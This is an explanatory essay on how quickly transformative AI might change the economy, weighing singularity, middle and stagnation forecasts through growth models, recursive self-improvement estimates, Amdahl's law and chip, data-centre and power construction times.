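# Singularity or stagnation: how fast will transformative AI change the economy?

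## What do the singularity and stagnation forecasts disagree about?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Economists, AI developers and forecasters disagree about how soon that change would come once AI systems are very capable, and their estimates range from a few days to most of a century. Dario Amodei described both ends of that range in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and rejected them. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models.

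His essay is about what he calls powerful AI, a system more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which can work alone on a task for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He assumes that such a system arrives and asks how quickly the world would change afterwards. He describes two extreme views. In the first, which he labels the Singularity, superior intelligence builds on itself and solves nearly every scientific and engineering problem within "seconds or days". In the second, missing data or social obstacles limit progress so much that intelligence beyond the human level "will add very little". The first view is about the speed of change and the second is about its size, so they are not quite opposites.

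A month later, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he gave timescales for both extremes. The fast extreme starts from the way change has sped up over the history of life, from single cells to mammals, apes, humans and then, very quickly, industry. On this view, the acceleration continues past the human level because AI models build better models, which build better ones still. A simple differential equation, in which AI capability grows faster the more capable the AI is, then implies that every possible invention will be made about five days after the first AI passes human ability. Amodei admits that he is "caricaturing this a little bit", and he names nobody who holds the five-day version.

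Amodei has more sympathy for the slow extreme. Computers and the internet raised productivity less than many people had expected, large organisations change slowly, and poor countries still lack technologies that are common in rich ones. Given that record, someone could consider AI a remarkable technical achievement and still expect radical change to take 50 or 100 years. Amodei thinks the economist Tyler Cowen holds this view, but that looks doubtful, because in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which by his account took up to forty years.

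Amodei's guess, which he calls an instinct, is five to ten years. He contrasts it with five to ten hours at one extreme and 50 to 100 years at the other. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because many of Anthropic's customers are large enterprises, which have more reason to buy AI now if they expect it to change their business soon. His description of the extremes is therefore worth checking against people whose views are close to them.

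The singularity view, in a form that people do defend, is that AI improving AI will transform the economy within days to a few years. The stagnation view is that institutions, established firms and slow sectors will keep growth near its past rate for decades, however capable AI becomes. In middle views, the transformation is roughly five years to a few decades away and will reach some sectors long before others.

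### Capability, diffusion and output

A forecast such as "AI will transform the economy by 2035" combines three separate predictions about what AI will be able to do, how fast firms, households and governments will adopt it, and how much output will rise once they do.

People often give one answer to all of these questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of capability with a forecast of diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy. They surveyed economists, AI company staff and other groups, and described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030. They told respondents that the descriptions covered what AI systems could do, whether or not anyone had deployed them. The experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they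 held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. But "effects" in that survey still covers both how widely people use AI and what that use achieves, and either can be high while the other is low.

A hypothetical heat pump installer employs fifteen fitters and five office staff, who draw up plans, write quotations and apply for permits. Together they complete 300 installations a year. Now a software company releases an AI system that does all the office work as well as the five people do. This changes the answer to the capability question, but the firm still completes 300 installations a year with the same twenty people. The owner may not have heard of the system, her insurer may require an engineer's signature on every plan, or her customer records may be in a program that the AI cannot open.

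Three years later she buys the system and uses it for every plan and permit. AI has now diffused to this firm, but the firm's output has not changed, because fifteen fitters can install at most 300 heat pumps a year. If the five office workers retrain as fitters, the firm completes 400 installations, a third more than before. If she dismisses them, the firm completes the same 300 with fifteen people, and the wider economy's output rises only if the five find useful work elsewhere.

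By contrast, a much simpler program that plans the fitters' routes and cuts their driving time might allow 330 installations, raising output by a tenth despite its very modest capability. If all twenty employees used a chatbot to polish their e-mails, a statistician counting AI users would include the whole firm, even though it would install no more heat pumps than before.

People who hold the singularity view expect capable enough AI to settle the other two questions quickly, because an AI that can do the office work will soon design a robot that fits heat pumps and a cheap factory to build it. Those who expect stagnation can accept everything that AI developers claim about their systems and still think that insurers, permit offices and the shortage of fitters will determine how fast the economy changes.

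### Diffusion and general-purpose technologies

Diffusion has two parts that a single adoption figure can hide. One is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or firm (three years for the heat pump installer). The other is how intensively people use the technology once they have it. A firm counts as an adopter whether it runs one plan in ten through an AI system or all of them. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its ceiling. Early on, a steep S-curve can look much like a shallow one, which makes it hard for forecasters to tell them apart.

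Electricity and computing are used across more of the economy than most inventions. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) identifies three characteristics: many sectors use them as inputs, they have a lot of room for technical improvement, and they make research more productive in the sectors that use them. For example, a better electric motor helps toolmakers invent better machine tools. The paper lists the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as likely examples.

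The maker of a general-purpose technology and its users depend on each other's inventions, but neither can easily foresee what the other will develop. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary arm's-length sales, both will innovate too little and too late. If AI is a technology of this type, its full effect will come only after many inventions outside the AI companies. The singularity and stagnation views disagree partly about whether AI could make those inventions itself.

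### Productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. When the heat pump installer dismissed her office staff and kept output at 300, fifteen people produced what twenty had produced, and labour productivity rose by a third. That figure does not include what she pays for the AI system.

Total factor productivity (TFP) takes the payment into account, because it measures output relative to the combined input of labour and capital (equipment, buildings, software and the like). If the AI system costs as much as the five salaries did, the firm gets the same output from the same total inputs, and its TFP does not change. If the system costs only one salary, the firm uses the equivalent of sixteen salaries instead of twenty, and TFP rises by a quarter (leaving vans and materials aside). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total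 Factor Productivity?*, makes the same point with a trench-digging company whose excavator costs as much as the eight workers it replaces.

For a whole economy, statisticians start from a model by the economist Robert Solow:

Q = A × f(K, L)

Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which TFP measures. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that the measured inputs don't explain. That includes new technology, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to better uses.

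AI can fall under more than one of these letters. A data centre is capital, an AI system that does a clerk's job resembles extra labour, and an AI system that finds a better production method raises A. Cowen thinks AI is some of each, and doubts that the standard growth models can give reliable answers about it. Forecasts also can't be compared directly when some economists state AI's effect in points of TFP growth and others in points of labour productivity or of gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of a country). For example, a boom in data centre construction can raise GDP for years while TFP stays flat.

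### What a growth rate means

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. Timothy Taylor, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), cites this figure from the growth economist Charles Jones, who stresses that electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during those years without changing the long-run rate. Karger and colleagues put the typical official and private baseline forecast for US GDP growth at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. These forecasts are for total output, which grows faster than income per person whenever the population grows.

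Output that grows by a fraction g each year doubles after ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth, about 7 years at 10%, and under 3 years at 30%. Several East Asian economies grew at roughly 10% a year in the late twentieth century, as Amodei notes, though they were catching up with richer countries. Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times as fast as in recent decades, and they often put the threshold at 30% a year. Over thirty years, 2% growth multiplies output by 1.8, 10% growth by 17, and 30% growth by about 2,600.

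Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. On top of 2% growth, that would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, but only about 2.5% larger after five. An ordinary recession could hide a gap that small. So a few years of growth figures could refute a forecast of imminent explosive growth, but they could hardly distinguish Cowen's forecast from one in which AI adds nothing.

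A forecaster may also be predicting a one-time gain. If AI made the economy 16% more productive over ten years and then had no further effect, growth would be about 1.5 points higher for a decade and then return to 2%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points of extra TFP growth a year, a figure included in the review by Karger and colleagues. They expect such a gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

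### Who holds which position

Forecasters can reach similar low estimates for different reasons. Daron Acemoglu, also in that review, estimates that realistic near-term adoption of AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, because most of the tasks AI can affect are of low value or beyond what it can yet do reliably. Better AI would weaken part of that argument but not Cowen's, since he is optimistic about AI's future capabilities. The constraints he lists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), include energy, regulation, data and sluggish institutions.

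Many growth economists think the main constraint is weak links, which are necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output, like fitting heat pumps in the invented firm. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the two camps' disagreement to this idea. It cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

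Outside academic economics, the Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two widely read forecasts. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of transformation on a short timeline. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect the transformation to take decades.

Amodei's time scale below starts when powerful AI arrives, while most of the others start from the present.

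| Position | Time scale | Limiting factor | Who defends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singularity view | Days to a few years | How fast AI can improve AI | The *AI 2027* team, at the scale of years |
| Explosive growth this century | Roughly even odds by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labour | Regulation, physical limits, keeping AI to human intentions | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, as Karger and colleagues report |
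| Middle view, fast end | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Speed of the physical world, data, complexity, human rules and habits | Amodei |
| Middle view, slow end | Decades | How fast people and organisations adapt | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Weak links | Modest effects for a decade or two (Taylor's wording), large ones later | Tasks that nobody has yet automated | Jones |
| Close to the stagnation view | Half a point of extra growth a year, adding up over decades | Institutions, regulation, energy, data | Cowen |
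| Small near-term effect | Near term only | Too few valuable tasks that AI does reliably | Acemoglu |

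## Why do some expect the economy to change within months or a few years?

The idea behind the singularity view dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He thought the first one would probably be built before the end of the twentieth century, but he didn't say how long the explosion would take or how it would affect economic output.

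Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" for this event in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. These dates are also for the arrival of the machine, and Vinge thought existing models would be useless for predicting what came afterwards.

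*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a scenario in which an AI company has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The wider economy changes in 2028, when governments open special zones where companies can build robot factories without the usual permits. The authors called 2027 a likely year, though their median guesses were somewhat later. Even in this scenario, diminishing returns to coding labour slow progress. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its superhuman programmer, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before.

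People who expect fast change usually think AI will speed up AI research first and the wider economy second. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a version of this argument, in which robotics may take longer and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. But once AI can automate AI research, the argument goes, "that's enough", because the automated researchers will solve the remaining problems themselves. This forecast depends on two claims, that AI research can speed itself up and that the rest of the economy will then follow quickly.

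### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Suppose researchers make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI systems, or smarter ones. If those systems can do AI research, they add to the research workforce, which then finds the next improvement sooner and grows again.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

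Economists describe research with an equation that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies to AI:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, λ measures how much an increase in effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, E doesn't depend on A. A company that wants steady progress has to keep hiring, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

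Now suppose AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A (and collecting the constants into c) gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+φ), where φ = λ − β

If φ is negative, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If φ is zero, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises with A.

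If A starts at 1, with c = 0.02 and φ = 1, growth starts at 2% a year. The growth rate rises with A, so A first doubles after 25 years, compared with about 35 years at a constant 2%. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The exact solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years.

| Year | A | Growth rate per year | Years to the next doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
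| 0 | 1 | 2% | 25 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 6.3 |
| 43.8 | 8 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 46.9 | 16 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 48.4 | 32 | 64% | 0.8 |

The doubling times add up to 50 years, so A becomes infinite in year 50. This is the mathematical singularity behind the five-day forecast that Amodei caricatured. Growth rises slowly at first, from 2% to 2.5% in the first decade, and passes 30% a year (the usual threshold for explosive growth) only a little over three years before the singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* points out that the equation doesn't show how early an observer could tell this path from steady exponential growth, how uncertain the final date is, or what effect a delay in deployment would have.

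A population forecast from 1960 shows the risk of extrapolating a curve of this shape. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper because people chose to have fewer children, which their equation did not account for.

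### What a minimum doubling time does

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must eventually stop the doublings from getting shorter. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a year, because it takes time to train a new model, run an experiment or build a factory. The first five doublings in the table are unchanged. From year 48.4 on, A grows exponentially, doubling once a year, and in year 50 it reaches about 95 instead of infinity.

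A minimum doubling time therefore rules out a singularity, but not necessarily explosive growth. With a minimum of five years, growth levels off at about 15% a year. To keep growth below 30% for good, the minimum has to be longer than about 2.6 years. People who object that "physical things take time" are right that growth can't become infinite, but they also need to say how much time, which the next section discusses.

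The minimum could be short for software. According to Chan and colleagues, the most important slow step in AI research is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. If each doubling needed one three-month run, A could grow sixteenfold in a year. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly after training. But Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these slow steps delay progress. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

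The sign of φ depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the automated workforce eventually more than doubles the software's efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

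The result depends heavily on those two conditions. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues say that the limited evidence available rules out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Internet data is also on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Programming and mathematics rely on it less, because a model can generate its own attempts and check them.

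### Workers that can be copied

The explosive growth described so far is only in software. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the best-known argument that the whole economy would follow. They apply the 30% threshold to world output and begin with how labour differs from other inputs.

Firms can use their profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the population, which depends on births. Economists say that capital is accumulable and labour is not. If an AI system can do a worker's job, and a company can make another copy by buying more chips, labour becomes accumulable too.

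Standard figures show how much this matters. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour a weight of 0.7 in production and capital a weight of 0.3. They also use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the returns to research for the US economy as a whole are about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If an economy doubles its machines and its research spending while its workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(0.3+0.32), or about 1.5. Because output grows by less than investment, growth slows over time.

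If the economy can double its workers as well, the physical inputs double output and better technology multiplies it by a further 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as large, enough to more than double the inputs again. This is increasing returns to scale, and it leads to the same kind of equation as before, with output in place of A. It requires the combined weight of the inputs that can be accumulated to exceed 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Capital alone is far below this threshold, but capital and labour together are well above it.

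The figure of 0.32 is also far below the 1.2 to 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill found for AI software. Ideas get harder to find much faster in the wider economy than in AI software, so better research alone would not make growth explode there. In their review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating research might not raise growth dramatically on its own, whereas fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would do so even without automated research.

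Erdil and Besiroglu's other two drivers don't depend on this feedback from new technology. One is how fast a digital workforce could grow. They took a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and calculated that hardware to match it costs about $15,000 per worker. At that price, their model gives growth above 30% a year if the economy invests a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate. But the brain estimate is very uncertain, and if the true figure is ten times higher, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 hardware prices, though those prices had been halving about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

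The remaining driver is a one-time jump in output. Even if people still have to do a tenth of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output a hundredfold under one plausible assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another. (A later section covers how much the remaining tasks hold growth down.) A hundredfold rise means average growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years and 12% if it takes forty. The slower rate would be extraordinary but not explosive. The authors consider this the weakest of the three arguments, partly because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

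### Does the fast view ignore limits?

Erdil and Besiroglu spend about half of their paper on nine objections and say how likely each is to prevent explosive growth this century, using "unlikely" to mean 10–33% and "very unlikely" to mean 1–10%. The common criticism that the fast view ignores physical and social limits is therefore not a fair description of their paper.

| Objection | Part of their reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
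| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold for decades, in most of the world, against strong incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy use could each grow at least a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is too gradual | Thirty to forty years looks like the slowest plausible pace, and the last tasks add the most | Unlikely |
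| AI is too hard to control to be worth deploying | It would have to keep a large share of tasks in human hands | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Revisions to past GDP figures show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Copying workers raises output even without new technology | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Output still rises about eightfold if a quarter of tasks stay human | Very unlikely |
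| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither turned labour into something that investment can multiply | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets a ceiling | The ceiling is thousands of times above present energy use | Very unlikely |

Each of the nine objections may have only a small chance of blocking explosive growth, but those chances add up. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent, because very capable AI that can get round one bottleneck can probably get round others. They conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is "about as likely as not" (33–66%), provided that AI able to do most or all human work arrives this century. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonable, and high confidence in either direction unwarranted.

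The reply on physics is convincing because the physical limits are so far away. The reply on regulation is less convincing. It relies partly on Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took the workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway. The example suggests that governments can't hold back a valuable technology forever. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can hold one back for ten or twenty years, which would be long enough to make a forecast of months or a few years wrong.

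The paper also makes a weaker claim than the singularity view, since explosive growth that began in 2085 would satisfy its definition. A delay of thirty years would hardly affect the paper's odds but would refute *AI 2027*. Erdil and Besiroglu give a serious reason to think growth could become very fast, but they leave open when that would happen.

### Software, chips and robots

Later models estimate the timing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a network of research sectors in which, for example, better software speeds up chip design and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating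 software research and only 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The result depends on that last condition and on the starting point, since the simulation assumes that software research is completely automated and doesn't predict when that will happen. "Singularity" here means that the equations go to infinity, as A did in year 50. With a minimum doubling time, the result would instead be fast exponential growth of the kind worked out above.

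Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three loops according to what they improve. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest of the three because factories take years to build. New chip designs also have to be manufactured, while developers can use better software almost immediately. A forecast of change within months therefore depends on the software loop, which Forethought considers the least likely to sustain acceleration alone.

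In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion driven by that loop would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. That would be a large acceleration, but much slower than producing every possible invention in five days.

AI would also need robots to change the physical economy. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate that if AI did all the thinking and physical technology stayed at today's level, robots and the factories that build them could reproduce themselves about once a year. This is the one-year minimum from the earlier example, and the robot part of the economy would grow roughly 100% a year. No national economy has come close to that rate. The fastest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is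 China, which grew about 15% in its best years.

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of people wrote most of them. Davidson wrote or co-wrote nearly all the estimates in this part of the debate and co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Korinek co-wrote that paper, the network model and the review with Trammell. The works also use the same family of growth models, so if the models leave out something important about research, the estimates will all be wrong in the same direction.

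### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work inside the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% in August. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months.

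These are the companies' own numbers, and they measure activity rather than results. A laboratory, like the heat pump installer's office, can automate a large share of its tasks without producing results much faster if the remaining tasks limit its speed. For example, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the more useful question of whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating if nobody adds more people or chips. They disagree with Good's "unquestionably", because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can stop an explosion even after full automation. They test this by following one improvement around the loop, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

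If AI software becomes 1% more efficient, the index rises by about 0.065 points on past trends. If each point made research 15% more productive, research effort would then rise by about 1%. By one estimate, software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, matching the original improvement. Each round of improvement would be larger than the last if a point raised research productivity by more than 15%. With a smaller gain, the rounds would shrink and the acceleration would die out.

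Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points on the index. Over roughly the same period, the speed-up that the company's engineers reported rose from about nothing to fourfold, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement returns about 0.6% after one round, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration was not sustaining itself over this period. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it.

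The best available estimate is that the loop is still too weak, but a modest change in either the 9% estimate or the 15% threshold could reverse that finding. The 9% relies on the fourfold figure from a survey of staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If so, the true figure is below 9%. Other considerations suggest a higher figure. An influential trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. If that was also true of Anthropic's engineers, they started from a lower point and gained more per point on the index. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. The 15% threshold assumes returns to research of exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, it falls to between 13% and 8%, and at 8% the existing 9% would be enough.

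Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, which measures AI capabilities, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (hardware and software progress combined) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could do that without tripling the growth in effective computing power.

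*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that enough automated researchers can make up for a lack of ability. Under that assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper considers this implausible, so its model separates efficiency, which adds more automated researchers of the same kind, from capability, which extends the range of research tasks that AI can do at all. If this is right, cheaper copies of today's models will not start an intelligence explosion while important research tasks remain beyond them.

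Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI system can quickly test whether a change to its own training code helped, and feedback is also quick in much of mathematics and programming. Feedback from a biology experiment is slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to solve old mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stays slow. However, a narrow system might also discover methods that let AI learn those fields much faster.

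## What physical limits would a far more capable AI still face?

Even a very fast AI would have to wait days or weeks for a cell culture to grow. Amodei thinks such delays are the main reason powerful AI would not transform the world in days.

Amodei explains why with an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has no spare planes, hiring more pilots adds almost nothing. Economists would say the marginal return to pilots (the gain from adding one more) is low. Amodei proposes talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. In the heat pump firm, the return to better office software was close to zero as long as fifteen fitters did all the installing.

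On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said AI could understand biology much better than people do, because each specialist understands only a small part of a system as complicated as the immune system. In other fields, such as materials or resolving human conflicts, he thinks AI may not be able to do much better than people already do.

### Four limits that do not depend on people

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do. One is human rules and habits, which a later section covers. The other four would remain even if every government and company wanted the change.

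The speed of the outside world matters most for forecasts of months or years. Animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years. Ageing research is an extreme case. Amodei thinks AI might help scientists double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but that they might not know by then that they had succeeded, because the people treated would still have to live out the extra years.

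Missing data would also limit a far more capable AI. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent AI would have the same difficulty, though it might help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Intrinsic complexity limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every year, measuring the stars' positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast of their paths by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

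Physical law sets the last of these limits. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Today's chips use far more energy than that, so this limit will not constrain them soon. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. The amount of growth depends on how long the slow steps take and how much of a project they make up.

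### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. If a share p of the time goes to work that becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The same arithmetic applies to any job whose steps must happen one after another. In a hypothetical ten-year project to develop a new battery, engineers spend 40% of the time thinking and 60% waiting for test batteries to wear out. If AI did the thinking 100 times faster, it would take about two weeks instead of four years, but the six years of waiting would remain.

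| Change | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, waiting halved | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 |

Making thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves only about four more months, and the project would still take six years even if thinking were infinitely fast. Once thinking is fast, almost all further time savings have to come from shortening the wait.

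Amdahl's formula treats the waiting time as fixed, which people who expect rapid change dispute. Good engineers choose better tests and need fewer of them, so smarter AI might shorten the six years too. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but current construction and trial times show how much delay AI would have to shorten or avoid.

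### Chip factories, data centres and power

C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the capacity and ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". Wei had a reason to stress the difficulty, since analysts on both calls were asking him about new competitors.

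Physics explains only part of these times. In early 2025 an executive of Exyte, which builds chip factories, said that going from permits and design to the first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. He compared this with about 20 months for a very large factory in Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work round the clock. Experience also shortens construction. TSMC took about five years to bring its first Arizona factory into production, but it plans to build later ones in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

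Data centres are quicker to build. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks their construction through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Some of those times were projections, but by November 2026 several sites were roughly that large. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at each of the three largest could draw between 824 and 1,037 megawatts, excluding cooling.

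Connecting a data centre to power can take longer than constructing the building. According to Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and its power connection takes four years on average. In 2022 the connection took 12 to 18 months. Power equipment is also scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, which summarises a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

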